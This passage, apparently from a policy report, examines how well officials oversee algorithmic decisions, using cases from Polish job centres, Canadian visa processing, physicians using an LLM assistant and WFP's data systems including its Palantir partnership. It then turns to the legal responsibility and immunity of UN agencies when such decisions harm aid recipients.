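| Officials keep the discretion to depart from the output | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to depart in the wrong cases |
| Human input must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No policy defines the word |

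One of Green's main conclusions is that people oversee algorithms poorly. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the real rate. American judges often err in the other direction by overriding risk-score recommendations to release defendants. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces undue deference but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

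Green thinks the reviewing official's job is close to impossible. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

He also concludes that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it needs to be accurate. Because judges would review the score, the court could avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough. Requiring human review can also shift blame from the people who chose the tool to the person who signs the decision.

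Green therefore wants agencies to justify both the tool and the oversight before using either. An agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the algorithm is reliable. It would also need evidence from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, that staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright, such as predictive policing.

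Much of Green's evidence comes from American courts and police and from laboratory experiments, but he also cites a case where human oversight worked better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which families to investigate, and found that they overrode many of the score's errors. Green also accepts that better design might help, and calls the limit of human oversight an open empirical question. His proposal allows for good reviewers, since an agency that thinks its reviewers are good should be able to show it.

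### Blanket deference and selective agreement

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a border officer misses a suspicious traveller because the software gave no alert. In an error of commission, she detains a traveller the software has flagged, although his date of birth shows he is not the man on the list. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

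People may also follow advice when it fits what they already believe. Two experiments tested this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

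The selective pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm. The scandal may have made officials more careful, but one follow-up isn't enough to establish how long such care lasts.

Selective agreement is harder to detect than blanket deference. Suppose a field officer moves 30 households from her own ethnic group up a ranked list of aid recipients and makes no other changes. Her agency would rightly infer from her override rate that she was exercising independent judgement, but it would notice the bias only if it compared the households she moved with similar ones she left alone.

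### Polish clerks and a tool they disliked

Poland introduced a profiling system in 2014 to divide unemployed people into three groups. The software used 24 pieces of information, eight from the person's registration and 16 from an interview with a clerk. It scored each answer or combination of answers from 0 to 8 and used the totals to assign a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2 percent of people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II, and 33 percent in profile III, where very little help was available.

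The clerk could accept or change the profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks at first changed just under 1 in 100 profiles, and later research put the figure below 4 in 100. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a case in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They had to write a justification only if they changed the profile.

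Automation bias is a poor explanation for this, because many staff had little faith in the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted to change it. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), a statistical analysis of the system, supported their doubts, finding that it failed basic standards for data quality and for choosing and using a model. The clerks kept their formal authority and often had the knowledge to disagree, but accepting the result was quicker and safer.

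According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, profiling was supposed to standardise how front-line staff selected people, so the ministry may have seen a low rate of changes as a success.

The override rate also understates the clerks' influence. They typed in the interview answers, and a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. Some clerks chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. AlgorithmWatch likewise reports that staff in some offices adjusted results to suit the job-seeker, while in many others the computer decided. The clerks used this influence without giving reasons or leaving a record that anyone could check.

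Ministry officials made the most consequential choice, which was how many people to put in each profile. They had tuned the scoring to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. In 2015 they changed these targets to 70 and 15 percent, and expected the change to affect hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk reviewing one file at a time had no way to see these targets and so could not have corrected them.

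Scrutiny from outside led to the system's end. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The state audit office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in profile III. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool used. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. This supports Green's preference for scrutinising the whole system, although in Poland the scrutiny succeeded only after the tool had been in use for about five years.

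### Canada hides the output from the officer

Canada's immigration department has tried to design its system so that officers don't simply defer to the model. The model sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse someone. An officer also reviews each applicant the model finds eligible, checks for other grounds to keep the person out, and can reopen the question of eligibility. This resembles the planned European travel authorisation, except that in Canada an officer also sees the easy cases.

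According to the department's impact assessment, which Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examine in *Is This Not Enough?*, officers don't learn the sorting rules or receive the model's analysis. Without that analysis, an officer can neither defer to the model nor correct it. She may still guess from the kind of files she receives that the model classified them as difficult.

The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. Government reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain. That helps the department's staff and auditors more than applicants, who can't see the rules.

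Das and colleagues also collected about 3,200 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. In one, a user says Canada refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, partly because of insufficient finances, although the friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. Under the department's rules, an officer makes every such refusal, so having a human decide evidently didn't give this applicant a reason he could understand.

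The posts come from people who chose to write about their problems, and only about 5 percent of the posts specifically concern temporary visas. The official documents describe how officers are supposed to work. Neither source can show how often officers disagree with the model or whether hiding its output leads to better decisions.

Officers may also depend on software at a later stage. Since 2018 the department has used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to condense visa files into summaries. Immigration lawyers have complained that some officers relied on these summaries instead of the full application. If the summary leaves out an employer's letter, an officer can exercise full discretion and still refuse an applicant who had proved he had a job to return to.

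### Advice from language models

Language models can give a reviewer reasons and sources as well as a score. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects experts. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

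The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They followed CORA selectively, switching to its answer 64 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and keeping their own answer 65 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

These averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed well sourced and answers that did not:

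| | No citation seemed to support CORA | A citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician held firm | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But the result is worrying for any institution that treats citations as a safeguard, because citations helped physicians accept good advice but also seem to have made bad advice harder to resist.

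The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. Although the tool improved the physicians' accuracy, they would have scored about 5 points higher by accepting every answer, so their review made the results worse on average. This is exactly the problem Green describes, and it could grow as models improve. The physicians saw answers based on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly. At that accuracy, reviewers would have fewer errors to find and more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

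In an exam question, however, the physician and the machine are given the same facts. A reviewer is more useful when she knows a fact the machine wasn't given, such as that a widow's son has died.

Benefits caseworkers have more to gain from advice, because their work is difficult and they often get it wrong. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, charity caseworkers without a chatbot answered only 49 percent of a set of hard but realistic questions correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which evaluated a chatbot for caseworkers through a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in the city, reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40 percent. The gains were largest in the hardest cases. Caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time, so its effect on everyday work is probably smaller than in the trial.

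Decisions made without such a tool are also often wrong. According to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), 44 percent of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect. An assistant that makes some mistakes could still reduce that share if caseworkers catch enough of them.

### What makes a review real

To test human review, it is better to measure how often reviewers accept the algorithm's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as Chanda and colleagues did, than how often they disagree with it. The disagreement rate is a common test, and European data protection guidance warns that a process may count as automated if people agree with the machine too often. But a clerk could reach any disagreement rate by changing files at random. Four conditions seem to matter most for how well reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones.

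An officer who must review 200 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, if she takes no breaks. That might be enough time to compare a name with a passport, but not to phone a family and ask about its income.

Suppose an officer is given 200 cases a day that a tool has already assessed, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. She can check 32 in an eight-hour day. If the tool is wrong in 20 of the 200 cases and she picks her 32 at random, she will find about 3 of the errors (20 × 32 ÷ 200 = 3.2). If the tool also gives a confidence score for each case, and half of its errors are among the 32 with the lowest scores, she could find 10 by checking those. Checking all 200 properly would take 50 hours, which would require seven officers. An agency that assigns the work to one officer has decided to let half or more of the errors through, even if its policy requires human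 oversight.

Time pressure may also make people more deferential, according to research that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews, as may complex tasks.

**Independent information.** The European officers could compare a hit with the passenger's identity, but a reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with. Green acknowledges that it can help to have her make a preliminary decision before she sees the output, as the physicians did for every question. Explaining the output is less reliable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies conflict on how explanations affect reliance, whereas telling people how uncertain a model is has reduced over-reliance.

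Authority to depart from the algorithm's output is the easiest condition to put in a rule. It achieved very little by itself in Poland, but it is still necessary. In Lebanon, field staff could not change a score, so better training or more time would not have changed the list.

**No penalty for departing from the output.** The Polish clerks had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the algorithm, and the hypothetical field officer with the ranked list of 4,000 households must do the same. Requiring a written reason may discourage favouritism, but it also discourages good corrections. An agency could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where the officer agreed.

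Accountability can make officials either less or more likely to defer to an algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they are socially accountable for their decisions. The Polish clerks were accountable too, but they worried about having to defend changing a profile, not about having to defend leaving a bad one in place.

The four conditions explain much of the contrast between the European officers and the Polish clerks. The officers had a fact to check, and most of the hits were wrong, so rejecting one was routine. The clerks had little time to judge how employable someone was, and disagreeing with the algorithm meant extra work and possible trouble.

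### Would international officials review any better?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from national settings: American courts, Polish job centres, Canadian visa offices, and charities in Los Angeles. The physicians came from many countries, but they were answering exam questions. International institutions differ from these settings in ways that probably make review harder, and in a few ways that may make it easier.

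Officials who know a family's situation tend to be far from those with the authority to act on it. A field officer may know that a family's house burned down, while the person who can change the family's category works in the capital or at headquarters. The UN refugee agency and WFP jointly advise that both agencies approve any change on appeal, which adds another step. A reviewer far from the camp has the family's record and score, which is roughly the information the model used, so she can add little that the model didn't take into account.

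Staff turnover probably makes this worse, because many international staff rotate between posts or work on short contracts. Someone who stays for less than a year has little chance to learn that the model underrates widows or that a village's records are out of date. Local staff who stay for years could supply some of this knowledge if asked. People hoping for a new contract also have a reason to avoid the kind of argument the Polish clerks feared.

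The effect of donor pressure is harder to predict. A donor that wants quick, uniform results discourages officers from departing from a formula. Where an agency keeps little in reserve, as WFP often did, adding one family could also mean removing another. But donors also fear scandals, and a donor that asks to see corrected errors as well as families reached would give officers a reason to look for errors.

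The Polish result applies least well to the systems that scan for outbreaks or methane, whose users expect most of the raw material to be irrelevant. The greater danger with those systems is still that they fail to show users an outbreak or a leak.

The result applies most readily to long lists of people, where most entries look plausible and the reviewer has only the record that produced the score. An officer who spent 2.4 minutes on each of the 4,000 households would need 20 full working days. An agency could test whether she would catch errors by adding a few dozen files with known mistakes and counting how many she corrects.

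## Who gains influence when officials lose it?

Dutch civil servants once had great freedom to decide which students received a grant. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to the civil servants' discretion after their office installed computers.

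The student grants office began as a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials deal directly with people and have substantial discretion. From the mid-1960s it gradually became a screen-level bureaucracy, as computers stored students' details and printed the decisions, then took over more and more of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, software settles nearly every case and there are no front-line officials left. The people with the most discretion are now the systems analysts and software designers. For example, when an applicant's parent was a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts, an official used to estimate the parent's income. Now a designer decides once how the software will treat all shopkeepers' children.

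Bovens and Zouridis think computers have almost perfected the implementation of the law, and few people would want the sewing rule back. But they worry about the designers' discretion and whether difficult cases still get a fair hearing. The traditional checks on officials, such as a superior's signature or an appeal to a court, apply to decisions about one person at a time.

The people who designed the scoring had more say over the results than the staff who dealt with refugees in Lebanon and job-seekers in Poland. But discretion occasionally disappears altogether, as with the Ebola insurance money that no World Bank official could release.

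### How well does this fit international institutions?

The Dutch office applied the law of a single country, whereas WFP works in more than 80 countries, through partners and alongside governments, and still has frontline staff. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) found that the Mozambique office had formally adopted a new way of selecting recipients but had not fully put it into practice. In DR Congo and Ecuador, manual checks continued alongside SCOPE, WFP's platform for managing recipients' records, causing errors and delays.

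It can also be hard to identify the designers. WFP's SCOPE system now has a function that tracks food from the warehouse to the recipient. By mid-2025 the Ethiopia office had finished introducing it and 17 others were introducing it. The auditors found that WFP had not defined the responsibilities of headquarters units and country offices, and had no steering committee at headquarters to guide the system's requirements. Field staff can therefore lose discretion without anyone else clearly taking charge of it.

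### Headquarters and its data teams

*UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reports that WFP was moving from separate, custom-made tools to a principle of "build once, use many", according to its chief data officer, Magan Naidoo. Sharing systems saves scarce donor money and can improve controls. The Inspector General praised the Ethiopia and Lebanon offices for using biometrics and catching duplicate registrations.

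However, the team that builds a shared tool also decides what the tool can record. If the form has no place for money from relatives, a field officer in any country will struggle to record that a widow has lost the son who supported her.

According to WFP's *Audit Reports*, headcount at headquarters fell by 21 percent, from 4,329 in 2024 to 3,424 in March 2026, while the rest of WFP shrank by about 15 percent. If the data teams are gaining influence, it is because more of the work runs through their systems, not because headquarters is growing.

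WFP also now has fewer people who could check those systems. It removed its regional data protection leads in a 2025 restructuring. The Inspector General's office froze 11 positions and now estimates that it will audit high-risk parts of WFP every 3.1 years and low-risk parts every 13.7 years.

### WFP and Palantir

Palantir is an American data-analytics company whose largest customers include the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement. It began working with WFP on a pilot in 2017. In February 2019 the two announced a five-year partnership to bring WFP's data together on Foundry, a Palantir software platform.

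WFP gave no price in its announcement. Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* puts the deal at $45 million. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners, describes it as a "pro bono" agreement reportedly worth about that much. The letter also cites UN procurement data showing $2.5 million in related contracts between 2017 and 2024. If the campaigners are right, the $45 million is mostly the value of donated services, and WFP paid far less.

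WFP justified the partnership as a way to save money. The pilot supported Optimus, a WFP tool that compares the cost, nutritional value, source and delivery time of different foods. WFP credited Optimus with savings of more than $30 million. In Iraq, small changes such as swapping one food for a similar one helped cut the cost of a food basket by more than 10 percent. These savings are substantial, but we can't tell from them how much Palantir's software added to WFP's own tool.

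Within days, Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) warned that the deal could seriously undermine people's rights and damage WFP's reputation. The following week, Raymond, Walker McDonald and Chandran (2019) also raised serious problems in an opinion piece, but thought WFP was taking the right steps towards transparency.

WFP later built DOTS, a platform that runs on Foundry and combines data from across the agency. According to the campaigners, most of WFP's logistics and supply-chain operations now use it. The campaigners also quote or describe two audits that WFP did not publish. The other two documents in the table, an audit of how WFP manages suppliers (WFP, 2024) and the Inspector General's annual report, are public.

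| Date | Finding | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The contract let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement" | Reported by campaigners |
| May 2024 | Checks on suppliers in general did not properly cover data privacy, information security or continuity of service | Published |
| August 2025 | WFP had not adequately addressed privacy concerns about DOTS and had no clearly defined exit strategy | Leaked |
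| April 2026 | The governance of DOTS needed to improve | Published |

The last two rows may describe the same audit, because the annual report summarises work from 2025. The report's published text covers DOTS in half a sentence and does not mention Palantir or an exit strategy. A member of WFP's Board who relied on the report would have learned very little about the problem.

Campaigners say that WFP renewed its agreement with Palantir in July 2026 for another five years. But *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (Tech for Bad, 2026), a petition created on 11 August, says the contract was due to be signed that month, citing an investigation by France 24 and PassBlue. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described the renewal as still in preparation on 10 August. By December, more than 130 organisations were calling on WFP to end the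 contract, according to *Organisationer uppmanar WFP att bryta med Palantir* (Global Bar Magazine, 2026).

The two sides also disagree about what data the software handles. A WFP director, Jean-Martin Bauer, told a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that no data on recipients passed through the software. Campaigners reply that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the main applications used with SCOPE, for "data reconciliation".

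Both could be right. If a warehouse sends out 10,000 rations and SCOPE records 9,600 as received, staff can find the missing 400 by comparing totals, without any names. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* says the data include recipients "in aggregate form", which fits this explanation. Totals can still be sensitive in a war, since they could show where people have fled and which roads food convoys take. The campaigners acknowledge there is no proof that anyone has used the data to restrict civilians' access to food.

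Palantir's clearest gain is bargaining power. It doesn't choose who gets food, and none of this evidence shows it steering WFP's decisions, but it can charge more if switching to another system is expensive. Suppose a rival system would cost $4 million a year, plus $10 million to switch. Over five years the rival would cost $30 million, so Palantir could charge almost $6 million a year and still be cheaper. Without an exit plan, WFP may not know what leaving would cost. A free service can create the same dependence, because staff build their work around it before anyone has to ask what it is worth.

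This dependence could spread. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Drop Palantir* (2026) points out that WFP renewed the partnership as it was preparing to lead supply-chain reforms for the whole UN. Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, conclude from the deal's survival that objections from the public and the aid sector apparently can't stop such partnerships. One case is thin support for such a general conclusion, though this partnership did survive seven years of objections.

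### Donors

Donors have enough money to insist on particular data systems. Public donors gave $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that WFP received in 2025. The Inspector General reports that donors have attached increasingly complex demands to their contributions in recent years. If a donor wants proof that its wheat reached the right families, an agency with a digital record of every ration can supply it more easily than one with paper lists. Donors' reporting demands can therefore push agencies towards certain systems even if no donor asks for one by name.

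That influence is indirect, and weaker than making a data system a condition of funding. The Palantir case suggests that donors' influence over technology has limits. Martin and Tsui note that donors were among the critics of the 2019 agreement, yet WFP kept it. A donor who dislikes a supplier can threaten to withhold money, but the threat is hard to believe because hungry people would suffer most if the donor carried it out.

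### Governments

Host governments gain influence when an agency relies on their records. In Kenya, an error in the government's social registry could affect how much food a refugee family receives, because the registry helped shape the ration categories. Passenger screening gives governments even more power, because they run the UN's goTravel software and draw up the watch lists themselves.

Data systems can also reduce a government's influence. In Ethiopia, biometric controls are stronger and, according to the Inspector General, WFP relies less on local authorities to manage its partners. If an agency keeps its own register, a district official has less opportunity to add relatives to the list.

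But the agency then has a list that others may want. In May 2026 a cyberattack exposed data on 600,000 households in Gaza, The African Mirror reported. WFP said that the breach did not affect SCOPE and denied any connection with Palantir's software. The breach shows how much an agency may hold about people in a war zone, though it is not evidence of a government demanding data. If a government does demand such a list, the agency is in a weak position to refuse, because it usually needs that government's cooperation to deliver food.

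### Staff cuts at the UN Secretariat

Officials can also lose influence because there are fewer of them. On 24 November 2026, a journalist asked the Secretary-General's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, whether AI was replacing UN personnel. He replied that the UN used AI in analysis and translation to make people more efficient, and "always, always with a human in the loop" (Deen, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence at the UN*). When pressed, he acknowledged "about a 20% staff cut" the previous year and said that technology had led the UN to eliminate posts.

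In *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, an opinion piece from Geneva, Abdellaoui (2026) argues that AI can displace people without anyone being fired. She alleges that the UN's language services leave posts empty when people retire. She also says that the department responsible for meetings and documents has raised its productivity standards, partly because it expects gains from technology. The remaining staff are then responsible for more machine output.

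AI does not account for the whole 20 percent reduction in staff. Dujarric did not say how many posts technology had eliminated. WFP's headcount fell by 16 percent in a similar period, and its auditors trace the reductions to a sharp decline in contributions after October 2023. The UN's AI projects are also unlikely to have replaced a fifth of the staff, given their poor record so far. Sameer Chauhan, who directs the computing centre that serves UN agencies, told Smith that very few pilots achieve the outcomes people expected.

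Abdellaoui's argument is mainly about budgets. She warns that AI could become a justification for cuts under UN80, the UN's reform programme, which implies that the pressure to cut comes from elsewhere. AI may still matter a great deal if managers use its expected gains to decide which posts to leave empty, or to avoid refilling them when money returns. One could test this by comparing the language services with departments whose work AI can't yet do. If both lost the same share of posts, the budget is probably the main cause.

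Having fewer people weakens review, whatever the cause. If a team loses 20 percent of its members and its workload stays the same, everyone left has 25 percent more to do. A translator who used to spend 40 minutes checking a page would have 32. AI could make up for this by producing better drafts, but only if the drafts improve before the standard rises.

The governments with the largest diplomatic staffs would probably gain influence from weaker review. A large mission can have its own lawyers compare the French and English texts of a resolution, while a mission of three diplomats has to trust the UN's version.

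### Tools that give front-line staff more say

Some tools move influence to front-line staff. ITU is setting up a scheme in which staff can spend up to eight working hours a month on development and collaboration. Its chief information officer hopes that software requiring little or no programming will let teams automate their own work without depending on the IT department. If this succeeds, staff who know why a form causes trouble could fix it themselves.

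At another UN agency, staff are designing a translation tool with refugees who speak a minority language. The refugees can correct a mistranslated word before it ends up in someone's interview record. They would not have this influence over a finished product, and it does not extend to decisions about who receives aid.

DOTS makes WFP more dependent on Palantir, but it may also have given some field staff more influence. WFP says the platform helps them find information quickly, anticipate problems and work around them. A logistics officer who can see that a bridge is closed and that another warehouse has enough beans can reroute a convoy without waiting for headquarters.

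## Who is legally responsible when an algorithm-assisted decision does harm?

Suppliers, data teams, donors and governments may all influence who is on an aid list, but a refugee who loses her aid by mistake needs one of them to correct it. Suppose Mariam, a refugee, receives $60 a month from a UN agency for herself and three children. The agency hires a company to rank families with a predictive model. The company's software merges Mariam's record with that of a woman of the same name whose husband has a job, so the model scores Mariam's family as too well off for aid. Her payments stop for five months, and she loses $300, goes into debt and takes her eldest daughter out of school.

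Mariam would probably start at the field office. An officer there can correct her record and may be able to restart the payments, depending on the agency's complaint rules and budget. He is unlikely to have the authority to repay the $300, let alone compensate her for the debt or the lost schooling. She can't sue him, because the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives UN officials immunity from legal action over their official work. The Secretary-General can waive the immunity, and has a duty to do so if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

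The agency itself has the money and could simply admit the mistake. International law determines whether it has to.

### When is an organisation responsible?

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN General Assembly, adopted articles on this question in 2011. They are not a treaty, but they are the usual starting point. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), an organisation commits a wrongful act if:

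- the conduct is attributable to it, meaning that it counts legally as the organisation's own; and
- the conduct breaches an international obligation that binds the organisation.

Mariam could probably meet the first condition. An organisation is responsible for what its agents do, and an agent is any person or entity it has given the job of carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions. The officers who stop her payments are clearly agents. The company may be one too, since the Commission's commentary treats people who act on an organisation's instructions as its agents. The organisation remains responsible even if an agent exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided the agent was acting in an official capacity and within the organisation's functions.

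A contract that puts all the responsibility on the company wouldn't necessarily protect the agency. The commentary concludes that agreements between the UN and governments over who is responsible for peacekeeping troops cannot take away a third party's rights. The same reasoning should apply to a software contract that Mariam never signed. The Commission also accepts that the same conduct can be attributed to two bodies at once, though it doesn't expect this to happen often.

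Magda Pacholska, a legal scholar, studied how NATO and Frontex, the EU's border agency, buy and use AI surveillance technology. According to the Asser Institute (2023), where she did this research, she proposes a broader rule for AI that would treat equipment an organisation owns as its agent. If an AI system contributed to a wrongful act, the organisation could then be responsible even if nobody could explain the system's output or identify which of the many people involved had caused the harm. She also wants lawyers to review surveillance drones for their effects on privacy.

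Mariam doesn't need this broader rule. The agency's staff chose to use the ranking and to pay only the families above the cut-off, and both choices are attributable to the agency even if no official ever looked at her name. The rule might not help her anyway, because it covers equipment the organisation owns, and the agency may only be renting the model. It could matter more for a drone that does something its operators neither ordered nor expected.

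The second condition is a bigger obstacle. The UN is not a party to the main human rights treaties, so Mariam would have to find an obligation in general international law, the agency's founding documents or an agreement it has signed. None of these clearly entitles a particular refugee to $60 a month from a programme that might run out of money. She would have a better case if the model had systematically excluded an ethnic minority, because the ban on racial discrimination is among the least disputed rules of general international law.

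If she proved a breach, the agency would owe full reparation for material and moral damage. But the articles set out duties owed to states, other organisations and the international community as a whole. They leave open whether an individual has any rights of her own, and they don't create a court where she could claim them.

### Klabbers's doubts about the articles

Jan Klabbers, a scholar of international organisations, argues in *Responsibility as Opportunism* (2022) that the Commission adapted its rules for organisations from its rules for states, and that the concepts of obligation, attribution and causation all fit organisations badly. Pellet, another international lawyer, also argues that organisations are not states and should have a substantially different system of responsibility.

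A state usually controls its own police and courts, but an international organisation consists of states that it can't simply command. If NATO authorises force and Belgian troops kill someone, the death depended on both NATO's authorisation and Belgium's decision to act on it. Responsibility can be just as hard to assign when an organisation funds only part of a project. Klabbers discusses a water project in Lesotho that affected 573 people directly and about 20,000 indirectly. By some accounts, the World Bank funded as little as 3 percent of it.

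He also points out that most decisions by organisations balance competing interests, so somebody loses even when nobody has done anything wrong. This applies to much of the decision-making about aid lists. When the agencies in Kenya's camps gave nothing to the less vulnerable categories so that others could eat more, they made a policy choice that a court would hesitate to call a breach. Mariam's case is different, because nobody decided that a woman should lose her aid for having a common name. Klabbers accepts that an organisation should be responsible for obvious wrongdoing that breaches an obligation, but thinks such cases are rare.

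Causation may be easier to prove when an algorithm ranks families than when a village committee does, because the agency can correct the record and run the model again, provided it has kept that version of the model and the data. Suppose the money covers 1,500 families. If Mariam would have ranked 1,430th with the right record, the mistake cost her $300. If she would have ranked 1,560th, she would have received nothing anyway.

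### Immunity and the cholera victims in Haiti

Even with a perfect claim, Mariam would need a court that could hear it. The 1946 Convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives it. The immunity is meant to stop governments from using their courts to control an organisation that has to work in all their countries. In return, section 29 requires the UN to provide other ways of settling contract disputes and any others "of a private law character". A claim over a traffic accident with a UN truck would normally qualify.

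In the Haiti cholera case, the UN gave victims no way to settle their claims. In October 2010 cholera broke out downstream from a base of Nepalese peacekeepers whose sewage had contaminated a river. Nearly 10,000 people died. Lawyers filed claims with the UN for about 5,000 victims in 2011, but the UN refused to consider them. It said the claims would require a review of political and policy matters, so section 29 did not apply. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody had ever set one up.

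The victims sued in New York. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the UN kept its immunity even if it had broken its duty to offer another way of settling the claims. Later that year Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for the UN's role, and the UN announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and donors gave only a small fraction of the money.

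A claim over sewage in a river is about as close to an ordinary private dispute as a claim against the UN can be. If the UN could treat that as a policy matter, it could much more easily treat a claim about who should get food or cash that way. A national court would therefore almost certainly refuse to hear Mariam's claim, and she couldn't rely on section 29 to get a hearing elsewhere.

The International Law Commission adopted draft guidelines on this problem on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026), by the chair of the drafting committee, explains the compromises behind them. States are to respect the organisations' immunity, while organisations are to try to settle disputes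 with private parties and provide appropriate ways of doing so. This duty is wider than the one in section 29 because it isn't confined to contracts and private-law disputes. The agency therefore couldn't dismiss Mariam's claim just by calling the selection of recipients a policy matter. The guidelines also recommend taking account of any disparity between the parties, which in her case is enormous.

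The guidelines would still leave her far from a remedy, because they are recommendations and the drafters deliberately avoided any wording that would oblige an organisation to reach a settlement. Fife explained that an organisation must make provision for settling disputes but doesn't have to guarantee a result.

### Jam v. IFC: a narrower immunity for some organisations

American courts have narrowed the immunity of some other organisations. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, lent $450 million for a coal power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington, saying the plant had damaged their environment and livelihoods. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that an American statute from 1945 gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today. People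 can now sue organisations such as the IFC in the United States over some commercial activities, as they already could foreign governments.

The villagers still lost because lower courts later found that their case was essentially about what had happened in India, and the exception requires a closer connection to commercial activity in the United States. A borrower or supplier with an American contract would probably benefit more from the earlier ruling than a villager abroad. That ruling doesn't help Mariam, because the UN's wider immunity comes from a treaty rather than that statute.

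### The host state, and what courts achieved for Kadi

Mariam may be able to sue the host state in its own courts, but only for what the state itself did. She might have a claim under national law if the wrong record came from a government registry, or if a government department had run the selection, as Kenya's refugee department did in part. If the agency and its supplier made the whole list, the judge would have no government decision to review.

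The government could also take up her case with the agency. In other articles from 2006, the Commission proposed that a state may bring an international claim for a refugee whom it recognises and who lives lawfully in that state. But the government would have no duty to do so, and it may not want to quarrel over $300 with an agency that feeds thousands of people on its territory.

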